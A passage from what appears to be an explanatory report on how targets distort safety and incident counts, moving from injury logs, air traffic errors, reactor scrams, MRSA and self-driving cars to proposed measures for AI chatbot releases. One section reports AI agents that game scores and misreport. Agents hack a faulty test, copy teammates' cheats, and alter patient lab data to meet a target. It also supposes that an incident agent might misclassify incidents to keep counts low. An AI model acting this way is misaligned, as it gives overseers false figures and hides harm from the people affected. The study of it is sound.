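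| Planted event | Expected fall in recording if safety itself matters | Expected fall if only visibility matters |
|---|---|---|
| Visible service incident | Small | Small |
| Hidden service incident | Small | Large |
| Visible safety incident | Large | Small |
| Hidden safety incident | Large | Large |

Only the middle two rows can distinguish between the views. By the same conventions as for change failure rates, the experiment would need only about 30 planted events of each kind in each period to detect a fall in the recording rate from 90% to 60%. Staff must not be able to tell planted events from real ones, or they will record the planted ones carefully and learn to ignore the bonus.

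Researchers could compare how reports of minor and severe incidents change after a company introduces a target, without running an experiment. If visibility matters more than legal cost, reports of near misses should fall sharply while reports of deaths hardly change, because deaths are harder to hide. If legal cost matters more, companies should be most reluctant to record the severe cases that they could still keep private. Industries that have set targets for injuries and deaths offer some such evidence, though nobody there knows the true number of near misses.

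### Agents that pursue the score

So far, people have distorted these metrics. AI agents now write and deploy code, and a company can also have them sort incoming incidents and draft the reports. If the agents pursue the metric targets, managers may not get accurate figures even when they want them.

In 2022, the idea that AI systems would deliberately manipulate a metric was mostly a theoretical worry. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when training pushes a model to score well on an imperfect proxy. It didn't study deliberate manipulation of the proxy because its models weren't powerful enough for that, but it warned that future systems might be. Agents have since become capable of it. In the clinical trial scenario from Li and colleagues' benchmark, for example, an agent altered patients' laboratory results to reach its recruitment target.

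In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents learn reward hacking from one another. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent, and fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance.

Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code that recognised particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by making that test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer whenever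 it recognised the test's input.

Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In most experiments, the record labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected", depending on whether it had passed the tests. The table combines results from several experiments with the same model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
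| In a team with an empty record, knowing that code which passes is accepted | 33% |
| With only honest work in the record | 4% |
| With a teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| With an accepted cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| With a cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The second row illustrates Goodhart pressure. Vaid traced most of the difference from the first row to one sentence in the instructions, which defined an accepted submission as one that passes the visible tests. When lone agents got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

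The reviewer's result is the most discouraging because, although the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could see that it passed the test. Agents seem to treat acceptance partly as permission to cheat, and they can learn how from the code itself.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always spread.

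Warnings helped if they came early enough. When an honest agent warned others about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the record had already labeled the cheat as accepted.

Cheating and reporting also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a company shouldn't choose an agent for incident reports based on one ranking.

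Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so none of these agents handled incidents. In most experiments, Vaid also planted the first cheat. The 94% is therefore a poor basis for estimating a reporting share.

Vaid's agents couldn't pass the test with honest work, and an agent that reports incidents can face the same problem. If a company tells it to keep the month's incident count at zero and a real incident occurs, an honest report will fail the check. The closed tickets from earlier months then serve as the shared record. The agent might see that colleagues filed a similar case as user misuse and that the classification passed the check, and do the same.

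Incident reports could also be harder to police than code. Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule, and their cheats remained in the submissions, where a reader could find them. Deciding whether bad advice amounts to an incident takes judgement, so an agent can lean towards "no" without clearly breaking a rule, and if it never writes a report, there is nothing to inspect. If one model sorts every case, instead of 50 employees who vary in strictness, a small change in its threshold could move the whole company's reporting share from 90% to 60% at once.

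Vaid recommends that developers test models with other agents' graded work visible to them. A company that tests its incident agent alone, with no past tickets to read, may overestimate how much the agent will report once it can read a year of closed tickets.

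## What happened when other industries set targets on safety counts

Employers, regulators and customers in other industries have rewarded low counts of injuries, near collisions and infections for decades. Their experience can help show whether targets distort safety counts of every kind or mainly counts of harms that outsiders can't see. Almost nobody ran an experiment, so the best evidence comes from comparing official counts with a second record that the people responsible for those counts didn't control.

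### Workplace injuries

US employers with more than ten workers generally have to keep a log of work injuries that need more than first aid, or that lead to time off, lighter duties or a transfer. From the log they calculate the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR:

TRIR = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

Since 200,000 hours is about a year's work for 100 people, the rate is roughly the percentage of workers injured in a year, with a cut that needs four stitches counted the same as a death. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) reports that companies use the rate to choose contractors and evaluate managers, and that it can affect their insurance premiums.

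The rate is mostly due to chance for all but the largest employers. In one of the paper's examples, one company had seven injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and another had 24 in six million hours, a rate of 0.8. The 95% intervals overlap (0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19), so chance could easily explain why the second company looks almost twice as safe. A company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 people working full time for a year, to estimate a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05.

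Hallowell and colleagues also analysed 15 years of monthly figures from ten construction companies. They concluded that 96% to 98% of the variation in the rate was random, that it took at least 100 months of data to predict a company's future rate reasonably well, and that the rate had no detectable association with deaths. The total given in the paper is 3.26 trillion working hours, which can't be right, because the ten companies would have needed more than 100 million full-time workers between them. The mistake may be only in the units, but it is a reason to be careful with the 96% to 98% estimate. The interval calculations don't depend on it.

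A manager who gets a bonus for a low injury rate is therefore often being rewarded for luck. That would be true even if everyone reported every injury, and many people don't report all of theirs.

Researchers need a second record to find out how many injuries are missing from official logs. A 2008 study by Probst and colleagues used medical claims from a large construction site in the north-western United States, where a single insurance programme covered the contractors. According to the abstract in CPWR's *Topics in Construction Safety and Health*, they compared the claims with the official logs of 38 contractors. The logs showed 3.11 injuries per 100 workers a year. The claims showed another 10.90 that should have been logged, so the contractors had left out more than three quarters of the injuries they should have recorded.

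The researchers also surveyed 1,390 employees about their company's safety climate, meaning how seriously they think the company takes safety. Companies with a poor climate failed to report 81% of eligible injuries, compared with 47% at companies with a good climate. At those rates, ten reported injuries would mean about 53 actual injuries at a company with a poor climate and about 19 at one with a good climate.

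This is some of the best evidence that a reported count can mislead anyone who compares companies. But it comes from one site, and it doesn't show that a target caused the gap, since a careless company may both treat its workers badly and keep poor records. *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement* (Probst, 2015), a later survey of 1,238 employees at 33 organisations, found that supervisors' enforcement of safety rules predicted how many accidents employees left unreported, though less strongly where the safety climate was good. A systematic review, *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, confirms that underreporting is common, but its measured size depends on the method.

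### Bonuses and punishments for injuries

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The US Government Accountability Office describes the case in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). The case doesn't show whether the bonuses discouraged workers from reporting problems.

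GAO distinguishes two kinds of incentive scheme. A rate-based scheme rewards workers for having few reported injuries, for example by paying $100 to each worker who reports none in a year. A behaviour-based scheme rewards actions such as pointing out a hazard. Several of the more than 50 experts and industry officials whom GAO interviewed thought that rate-based schemes could discourage reporting, especially if the injury is easy to hide, the reward is large, or one report makes the whole team lose its prize.

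The research was much less clear. GAO found six studies of incentive schemes. Only two tested whether the schemes affected reporting, and neither found an effect. Only one of those two covered rate-based schemes, and it measured nurses' impressions of how often colleagues in two states reported injuries, not actual reports. Three of the other studies found that schemes reduced recorded injuries, but they could not show how much of the reduction came from injuries going unreported.

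Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, surveyed 1,020 apprentices and also found little association between incentive schemes and reporting. But reporting was 50% less prevalent where employers disciplined workers for getting injured. Fewer than half of the apprentices said that people at their workplace reported injuries all or most of the time. These findings also rest on impressions collected at one moment, but they suggest that a company should worry more about what happens to people who report injuries than about small prizes.

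However, the case study *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* describes managers who wanted to reach a goal of no reported injuries and misunderstood the rules on what to record. It concludes that safety incentives there indirectly but significantly reduced reporting.

Targets on injury counts can harm injured workers as well as the data. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) surveyed a national sample of occupational health practitioners, such as the doctors and nurses who treat injured workers. More than a third said that a company or a worker had asked them to provide inadequate treatment in order to keep an injury off the company's log. One described a manager who took an injured worker from one provider to another until one certified that the injury needed only first aid.

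Of the practitioners who had felt pressure from workers to play down injuries, 61% knew of incentive schemes at the sites they served, compared with 41% of those who had felt no such pressure. The gap fits the experts' suspicion but doesn't prove it. Large manufacturers are more likely than small ones to have such schemes, and practitioners who treat workers from large sites may also encounter more pressure for other reasons. In the same survey, 72% of practitioners thought the schemes encouraged people to work safely.

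Pressure also comes from customers. In GAO's 2012 report, among manufacturers whose clients had asked for their injury rates before signing a contract, 38% had schemes that rewarded workers for low rates, compared with 13% of those whose clients hadn't asked. Both figures have wide margins of error, but a bank that asks a chatbot company for its incident count before buying could unintentionally encourage the company to reward staff for low counts.

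The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, was poorly placed to catch unrecorded injuries. It checked the records of about 250 worksites a year, out of roughly 130,000 in the dangerous industries it surveyed. Inspectors typically arrived two years after the injuries and didn't always interview workers, many of whom had left by then.

### Minor injuries disappear more easily than deaths

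If targets mainly distort what outsiders can't see, minor injuries should go unrecorded much more readily than serious ones. Several findings suggest that this happens.

Welch, Dong and colleagues report that the rate of injuries leading to lost working time at the largest US construction employers fell by as much as 92% between 1988 and 1999. Over roughly the same period, the rate of cases in which an injured person stayed at work on restricted duties rose from 0.7 to 1.2 per 100 full-time workers. Some of the improvement was probably real, and bringing injured people back on lighter work can be good for them. But an employer can also move an injury from the first category to the second by giving the worker desk work. Deaths, which employers can't reclassify this way, remained high.

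Employers can also lower their injury counts by reclassifying workers. In Massachusetts, at least 14% of construction employers wrongly classified workers as independent contractors, whose injuries they didn't have to record.

Injury records from the building of Denver International Airport were unusually complete and covered more than 32,000 employees and 31 million hours of work. They showed a total injury rate over twice the published national rate for the construction industry. Most of the difference was in injuries without lost working time, while the rates for injuries with lost time differed only modestly. The site may have been more dangerous than average, but that alone would probably have raised both rates, so better recording explains the pattern more easily.

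GAO also cites research at a large retail chain, where drug tests after accidents appeared to discourage employees from reporting relatively minor injuries that were easy to hide. Together these findings support the view that how visible an injury is strongly affects whether it gets reported. They don't rule out a separate effect of legal cost, because a serious injury is both harder to hide and more expensive to admit.

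### Air traffic controllers' errors

Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. If two come closer than that because of a controller's mistake, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls it an operational error. Most of these errors harm nobody, so they resemble near misses more than accidents.

For years, nearly 300 US facilities near airports relied on controllers to report their own errors. Managers at one of them, the radar facility for Dallas/Fort Worth, under-reported errors for seven years because they failed to investigate them. After auditors exposed this in 2005, the FAA promised that it wouldn't happen again. In 2008, investigators found that managers there had deliberately classified controllers' errors as pilots' errors or as "non-events", and that the FAA's own checks had missed it. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track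 and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) describes both episodes.

In July 2008 the FAA began to introduce ATSAP, a programme that lets controllers report errors without punishment. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012) explains how it works. A controller files a report online, and an analyst removes the names. A committee of three, one each from management, the union and the FAA's safety oversight service, then decides by consensus whether to accept the report. If it does, the FAA can't discipline the controller, though the committee can order training. Reports of crimes or gross negligence don't qualify.

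The programme reached every facility by October 2010. Recorded operational errors had been stable for several years, then rose 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal year 2010. The FAA said the increase was mostly because people were reporting more, which would have been good news.

The auditors could test that using figures from the FAA's en route centres, which guide aircraft at high altitude. These centres had used automatic error detection for years, so a new willingness to report should have affected their figures much less, but their errors still rose by 39%. The auditors also found that 147 of the new errors were landings in southern California that the FAA had reclassified after withdrawing a waiver that let aircraft land closer together than normal. The first, second and last rows of the table use the auditors' figures, and the third excludes the reclassified landings.

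| Facilities | Errors in 2009 | Errors in 2010 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route centres with automatic detection | 353 | 489 | 39% |
| All other facilities | 881 | 1,398 | 59% |
| All other facilities, without the reclassified landings | 881 | 1,251 | 42% |
| Total | 1,234 | 1,887 | 53% |

Excluding those landings, errors at the other facilities rose by 42%, hardly more than at the centres. The auditors conclude only that part of the increase was real. Judging by the table, greater openness may explain even less of it than they implied. However, better tools for replaying radar and voice recordings, and stricter rules on checking what pilots repeat back, could have raised the count at the centres too, so the real increase may have been smaller than 39%. According to ISHN, a trade magazine, GAO also thought that controllers were making more errors.

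The case shows that a rising count means little without something to compare it with. If a chatbot company stops punishing staff for reporting incidents and its count goes up by half, the FAA's explanation may be right, but the company can't know unless part of how it detects incidents stayed the same throughout.

### Confidentiality and moving definitions

By the end of 2011, ATSAP had collected more than 41,000 reports, and they led to fixes. For example, reports from Chicago showed that controllers weren't properly passing on word that construction had shortened a runway, and the FAA then issued an order that fixed the problem nationwide. The controllers' union argued that no other safety programme since 2008 had found and fixed more problems, according to ATC Network's *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety*.

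The protection that brought in these reports also made them hard to count. About half of all event reports described something missing from the FAA's official database. The committees didn't check these with the facility, because a manager might have worked out who had reported the mistake. So the FAA had thousands of reports that it couldn't verify and didn't add to its total. Not all of them were errors, and several people can report the same event, but the auditors had good reason to doubt the official count. One facility manager asked for data about local errors, but so much had been removed from the version he or she received that it was useless for analysis.

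The auditors thought the programme was sometimes too lenient. One committee accepted a report about a controller who had been watching a video player on duty, which the auditors considered misconduct rather than a safety problem. Committees ordered training in only 108 of about 8,500 cases in 2011. One committee refused to order it for a controller who had been certified in the position for eight days and had let a small plane and a Boeing 737 get dangerously close. It refused because the controller had no "performance history".

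The FAA also had targets of its own. In 2010 it aimed for no more than 2.05 serious and moderate errors per million operations, and it recorded 3.32. The next year it adopted a different measure:

high-risk rate = high-risk losses of separation × 1,000 ÷ all losses of separation

The goal was 20 or fewer high-risk events per 1,000 events, and the result was 24.5. A rate of 24.5 could mean 49 high-risk events among 2,000. If the FAA then found another 450 minor events, the rate would fall to 20 with just as many high-risk ones. This creates an incentive to report more events, which is better than the usual incentive to report fewer. But the rate would also improve if controllers made more minor mistakes.

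Incidents that have been detected can also drop out of the count when they are reclassified. In August 2011, controllers at Charlotte, North Carolina, let 157 flights take off or land on a runway while part of a disabled aircraft was inside its protected area. The FAA first classified these as runway incursions, then decided that safety hadn't been compromised and reclassified them as non-events. The official count of operational errors for 2011 was 1,895, almost unchanged from the year before. Including the 157 would have made it about 8% higher.

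Each decision may have been reasonable. One disabled plane is arguably one problem, just as one bad system prompt is one failed release however many conversations it affects. But the southern California landings added 147 errors to one year's total and the Charlotte decision removed 157 from the next, so the difference between the two totals would have reflected the FAA's definitions more than its controllers' performance.

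### Emergency shutdowns at nuclear reactors

A scram is a rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Automatic systems can trigger one, and so can an operator who sees something worrying. Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used unplanned scrams as one of its indicators of how well a plant is run:

scram rate = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours the reactor ran

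A rate above 3 can bring extra inspections. The count includes manual scrams, and when the indicator was new, people in the industry worried that this would make operators hesitate to order one. The NRC tried an alternative but kept counting manual scrams.

For example, suppose a reactor ran for 8,000 hours in the past year and had three scrams, a rate of 2.6. Then a pump starts to run abnormally. Shutting the reactor down would raise the rate to 3.5, which is over the threshold, but if the operator waits, the pump may recover and the rate would stay at 2.6.

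An engineer who is unsure whether to roll back a release faces the same choice, and in both cases the count penalises the precaution.

The nuclear operator has less to gain by waiting than in the earlier rollback example, though. If the pump is failing, an automatic system will probably shut down the reactor, and that scram counts too. With a 30% chance of a real fault, waiting leads to about 0.3 scrams on average. In the rollback example, with the same 30% chance, waiting led to an average of only 0.135 recorded failures, because harm can go unnoticed or unreported. Chatbots have no automatic system that reliably stops a release when its medical advice gets worse.

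But if the indicator left out manual scrams, an operator could keep a plant's record clean by shutting it down by hand just before the automatic system did, and the indicator would miss the faulty equipment. Counting only automatic rollbacks would have the same flaw.

The objection to the indicator was about what operators might do, and it isn't evidence that any of them delayed a shutdown. Operators have training, written procedures and a strong personal interest in avoiding an accident. A scram is nearly impossible to conceal, since the plant has to notify the NRC within hours and the NRC has inspectors on site. Even so, perfect records wouldn't remove every distortion, because a target can still affect whether people take the action being counted.

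### Infections in English hospitals

In hospitals, a high number of reports can be a good sign, because staff report more when they trust what will happen after they do. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* looked at accidents, such as needle injuries, that can infect nurses. Under-reporting was 23% less prevalent for each standard deviation higher that nurses rated the safety climate. Under-reporting was also 56% more prevalent among nurses who didn't know the reporting procedure or were unsure of it, so fear doesn't explain all the missing reports.

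These were accidents to staff, and nurses may be more or less willing to report a mistake that hurt a patient. The study also relied on nurses to say what they hadn't reported. But its result agrees with the one from the construction site, and both suggest that a regulator shouldn't assume the hospital with the fewest reports is the safest.

England's target for MRSA was a harder test of whether a safety count stays accurate when people are under pressure to lower it. MRSA is a bacterium that resists many antibiotics and can be fatal if it gets into the blood. In 2004 the government told hospitals to halve the number of MRSA bloodstream infections by 2008. Hospitals had to report every case, newspapers published the figures, and chief executives knew their jobs might depend on them.

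Cases in England fell from about 7,700 in 2003–04 to fewer than 3,000 in 2008–09. Given the evidence about injury logs, one might suspect that many cases went unrecorded.

Hospitals would have found it difficult to hide MRSA bloodstream infections, however. A doctor who suspects a bloodstream infection sends a blood sample to a laboratory, which identifies the bacterium. Laboratory staff have no reason to call MRSA something else, and the result stays on the laboratory's computer. A hospital that wanted to cheat would have had to take fewer blood samples, which would have put very sick patients at risk. Taking fewer samples would also have made other infections harder to find, yet recorded bloodstream infections with *E. coli*, which the same kind of test detects, rose during those years.

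Death certificates provide another check. The number mentioning MRSA in England and Wales fell from about 1,650 in 2006 to fewer than 800 in 2009. Doctors may have become more reluctant to write the word, but that is unlikely to explain a fall of more than half while the laboratory figures also dropped.

The fall was therefore almost certainly real, though it is less certain how much of it the target caused. Hospitals cleaned more thoroughly, screened patients and took more care with the tubes through which bacteria enter the blood, but some common strains of MRSA may also have been declining for other reasons. *E. coli* infections could have risen because hospitals concentrated on MRSA, which the target covered. However, many *E. coli* infections begin outside hospital, so the target probably wasn't the main reason for the rise.

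### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for AI incident counts, because regulators have collected data on these systems while companies were still changing them.

From the mid-2010s, California required companies that tested self-driving cars with a safety driver to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement occurs when the system fails or the driver has to take over for safety. Journalists divided each company's test miles by its disengagements and ranked the companies, although the state hadn't designed the reports for that purpose. Several companies, including ones that ranked well, objected to the comparison.

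A disengagement is usually a precaution. Suppose a car gets into 20 doubtful situations in 10,000 miles, two of which would end in a crash if nobody intervened. A cautious driver takes over all 20 times and prevents both crashes, which gives 500 miles per disengagement. A driver who waits until the danger is obvious takes over five times, preventing one crash but acting too late to prevent the other. That gives 2,000 miles per disengagement, so the second driver's company looks four times better in the ranking.

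Companies also had to decide which takeovers had been necessary for safety, and they could choose to test on easier roads. A company that tested on quiet suburban streets would have fewer disengagements than one that tested in the centre of San Francisco, even if its software was worse. Disengagements, like manual scrams and rollbacks, are also something that careful people do more often, so a higher count could reflect more care.

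Crashes are a better thing to count. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, including many minor ones. In June 2025 it relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and exempting some crashes with very little damage. A later fall in reports wouldn't necessarily mean that the cars had improved.

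The order doesn't require the companies to report all their miles, so the reports alone don't give a crash rate. Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, publishes its mileage and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. This comparison is difficult for minor crashes because human drivers often don't report them. It is fairer for crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

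Deaths are the hardest to hide, but they are too rare to be much use in judging a small fleet's safety. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. If a company's cars drive 100 million miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on their true rate is still about three per 100 million miles. To show with the same confidence that its rate is below one per 100 million miles, the company would need about 300 million miles without a death.

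Even a count that includes every crash can omit the worst part of one. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA, but its first reports didn't mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Three weeks after the crash, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and, in a separate criminal case, admitted submitting a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine.

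A table of crashes per mile would have correctly counted this as one crash from the start. The missing detail, the dragging, mattered most for safety because Cruise's software caused it, while another driver largely caused the first impact. A company that reports "one incident involving medical advice" could likewise give the right number but omit that its chatbot repeated the advice after the patient described getting worse.

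### Which counts held up

People corrupted counts most when the person who might get into trouble also wrote the record. Contractors kept their own injury logs, and managers in Dallas classified their own facility's errors. The MRSA figures stayed reliable because a laboratory made the diagnosis, and the en route centres' figures were more trustworthy because a computer flagged the errors. Both the hospitals and the centres were under pressure to keep their numbers low, so pressure alone doesn't make a count unreliable.

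These cases mostly support the view that whether a target distorts a count depends more on how visible the events are than on whether they concern safety. MRSA infections could be fatal, and the count stayed reliable under a national target with people's jobs at stake. Injuries that needed a few stitches were far less serious, and many went unreported. The carpenters' experience suggests that punishment also matters, as one would expect if people hide events that are likely to have bad consequences for them.

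But making an event visible only makes it harder to hide that it happened. Officials can still change which events count, as the FAA did in Charlotte, and a company can leave out the most damaging detail when it reports an event, as Cruise did. Some events are themselves precautions, such as manual scrams, disengagements and rollbacks, and people can lower those counts without misreporting anything by being less careful. Teams can lower their change failure rate this way even if every deployment and rollback is logged automatically.

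A chatbot company's outages are like the errors at the en route centres, since machines detect many of them. Its chatbot's harmful answers are more like the minor injuries on a building site. The contractors' figures for those injuries could be compared with an insurer's medical claims, but harmful chatbot answers usually leave no second record.

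## Measures that do not punish honest reporting

A chatbot company rarely has a second record like the construction site's medical claims, but it can create one. It can also choose measures that staff can't improve just by writing less down.

### Five measures for AI releases

Like DORA, the measures below count changes and time repairs. They also record the amount of use, the severity of the harm and who noticed it first.

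| Measure | Formula | Data needed | Who can calculate it | How a company could still game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases by type | Number of changes to weights, prompts, filters, routing, serving software and tools, each counted separately | An automatic record of what is running | The company; outsiders can find only a minimum | Ship changes that do nothing, or bundle many into one |
| Safety incidents per unit of exposure | Incidents of one severity ÷ millions of conversations | Incident list with severity grades, usage figures | The company, or a regulator that gets both | Grade harm too low, inflate usage, record less |
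| Time to detection | Time of detection − time the fault went live | Release log, first message or alert that identifies the problem | The company | Avoid looking for old faults |
| Time to containment | Time the fault stopped reaching users − time of detection | Incident log, rollout records | The company; outsiders can estimate it for public faults | Declare containment too early |
| Share found first by the company | Incidents the company found before outsiders ÷ all known incidents | Internal and outside reports with dates | The company; outsiders can check public cases | Log trivial problems, or claim later that staff already knew |

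A high or low release count is not good or bad in itself. A company needs the count to work out which change caused a problem, and separate counts for each type of change prevent 20 routine serving changes from obscuring one new model. A program could catch changes that bypass review, such as the edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025, by computing a fingerprint of the live prompts, filters and weights every few minutes and alerting staff if the fingerprint changes without a matching log entry.

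The second measure has to count only the exposure that could lead to the harm. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a month, 5 million of them about health, then ten medical incidents are 0.1 per million conversations but 2 per million health conversations. If a popular new game doubles the total number of conversations, the overall rate halves although patients are no safer, while the rate per health conversation stays the same. Each severity grade also needs its own rate, or a fall in minor incidents could offset a rise in deaths.

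In the medication example, detection took 240 hours. Containment took another 26 hours, until the last conversation with the bad prompt ended. If a company dates detection later to make containment look faster, detection looks slower by the same amount. The company should list these intervals individually rather than average them.

The share of incidents that a company finds before its users report them is a useful measure because it rises when staff report more of what they find, and it is fairly easy to understand. For example, OpenAI's automated tools caught a faulty version of o4-mini in June 2025, whereas users complained about Claude Code before Anthropic could reproduce the problems.

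### How the measures check one another

The table shows how different managers might change the figures of a company that knows of nine incidents in a year, three of which its staff found first.

| Management | Found first by staff | Found first by outsiders | Total | Share found first by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 6 | 9 | 33% |
| Discourages staff from reporting | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0% |
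| Logs nine trivial incidents | 12 | 6 | 18 | 67% |
| Prevents some incidents and looks harder for the rest | 9 | 3 | 12 | 75% |

The manager in the second row cuts the incident count by a third, but the share found first falls to zero. The manager in the third row improves that share by padding the log with nine extra incidents, which doubles the count. The severity grades would reveal the padding, because all nine would be in the lowest grade.

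In the last row, the count rises by a third, but anyone who sees both figures can tell that the company is finding problems before its users do.

These pairs work better than pairing deployment frequency with change failure rate, since a team can improve both of those by shipping empty changes. But they can still fail. If a company hides its complaint form, outsiders may report fewer incidents, and if it also stops staff from looking, the total number of known incidents falls while the share reported by outsiders hardly changes. No combination of measures based only on known incidents can rule this out, so the company also needs to estimate how many incidents went unreported.

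### Rollbacks and near misses

A company should count prompt rollbacks but set no target to reduce them, because a target would give engineers a reason to delay a rollback when they suspect a problem.

Some of these rollbacks will turn out to be unnecessary. The company can record them as precautions and not count them as failures, provided it has compared the old and new versions. Without that comparison, a manager could call every embarrassing rollback a precaution.

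Reviewing only the rollbacks would still make acting riskier for an engineer's career than waiting. The company should therefore also log rollbacks that were proposed but that the team decided against, and judge both kinds of decision on the evidence available at the time.

Near misses need similar treatment. If a pharmacist talks a patient out of following a chatbot's advice and then tells the AI company, the company learns about a dangerous answer before it hurts anyone. The easiest way to meet a target for fewer such reports is to make them harder to send. An AI company could instead promise not to discipline its staff for honest mistakes, as the FAA promised air traffic controllers.

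The number of near-miss reports is still informative without a target. If it halves while use and staffing stay the same, someone should find out whether the product improved or people stopped reporting. A target for more rollbacks or near misses would be a mistake too, because a team could meet it by releasing worse prompts and withdrawing them quickly.

### Whether more measures allow more selective reporting

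One objection to using five measures is that a company can almost always find one that improved and boast about it. If nothing has really changed, and the measures are independent and equally likely to rise or fall by chance, at least one of the five will improve 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Splitting incidents into severity grades gives the company even more measures to choose from.

This is a good objection to letting companies pick their own highlights, but a weaker one to having several measures, because a single number also involves choices, and those are harder to see. In the earlier example with 40 releases, a company could report a change failure rate of 7.5% or 17.5% depending on whether it counted the four undetermined incidents.

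A company should set its measures, definitions and publication dates in advance, and report every measure each time, including those that got worse and those it couldn't calculate. If a definition changes, the company should publish figures under both the old and new definitions for a year. It shouldn't combine the measures into one score, because the weights would give it another way to adjust the result. A company can still break these rules if nobody outside enforces them, and many readers will see only the press release.

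### Reading a random sample of conversations

The most direct way to look for unreported harm is to read conversations that nobody has complained about. The company draws them at random, and trained reviewers grade each one using a fixed, written rubric that defines each grade of harm with examples. If the rubric changes, reviewers should regrade some old conversations with the new version. Otherwise, the company won't know whether a change in the grades came from the chatbot or the rubric.

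A purely random sample wastes most of the reviewers' time on harmless conversations. Using an automatic filter and then sampling both what it flags and what it doesn't is more efficient. For example, the filter might flag 100,000 of a month's 100 million conversations.

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Harmful answers found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 10,000 |
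| Not flagged | 99.9 million | 20,000 | 2 | About 10,000 |

A company that counted only the harmful answers its filter caught would miss about half of the 20,000. The estimate of missed answers is rough because it depends on two conversations, and its 95% interval runs from about 1,200 to 36,000. To narrow that interval, the company would have to read many more unflagged conversations.

Reviewers also make mistakes. To measure how many harmful conversations they miss, the company can mix in some that it already knows are harmful. If reviewers recognise 16 of 20, they catch about 80%, and the estimate rises from 20,000 to 25,000. A second reader should confirm every answer marked as harmful, because even a few false alarms in 20,000 harmless conversations would outnumber the two real cases.

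Sampling conversations measures harmful answers rather than safety incidents, because many people ignore bad advice and reviewers usually can't see what a user did next. Sampling also can't find very rare events. At the invented background rate used in the earlier formula, 0.02 incidents per million conversations, a monthly sample of 20,000 would contain an incident about once in 200 years.

Companies can game a sample by choosing which conversations are eligible, so someone outside the team should draw it. The team shouldn't know which conversations are in it until the reviewers have finished. The reviewers would read private conversations, some about illness or suicide, so the company should remove names, limit access and tell users that it does this. Those limits may make some cases impossible to judge, and the company should publish how many.

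### Estimating incidents from two lists

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish there are. They catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch another batch and count how many are marked. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

A company can do the same with two lists of incidents. Its own list has 40, an outside list has 25, and 10 incidents are on both. The company therefore found 10 of the 25 outside incidents, or 40%. If it found 40% of all incidents, its 40 incidents imply a total of 100:

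estimated total = 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

incidents on neither list = 100 − (40 + 25 − 10) = 45

Both lists have to cover the same product and period and use the same definition of an incident. Even then the estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on the 10 matches. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 130.

The method also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not change an incident's chance of being on the other. AI incidents probably violate this assumption, since both employees and journalists are more likely to notice severe ones. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Splitting the same lists by severity shows how big the error can be.

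| Severity | Company's list | Outside list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 16 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| Minor | 24 | 15 | 2 | 180 |
| Sum of the two estimates | 40 | 25 | 10 | 200 |

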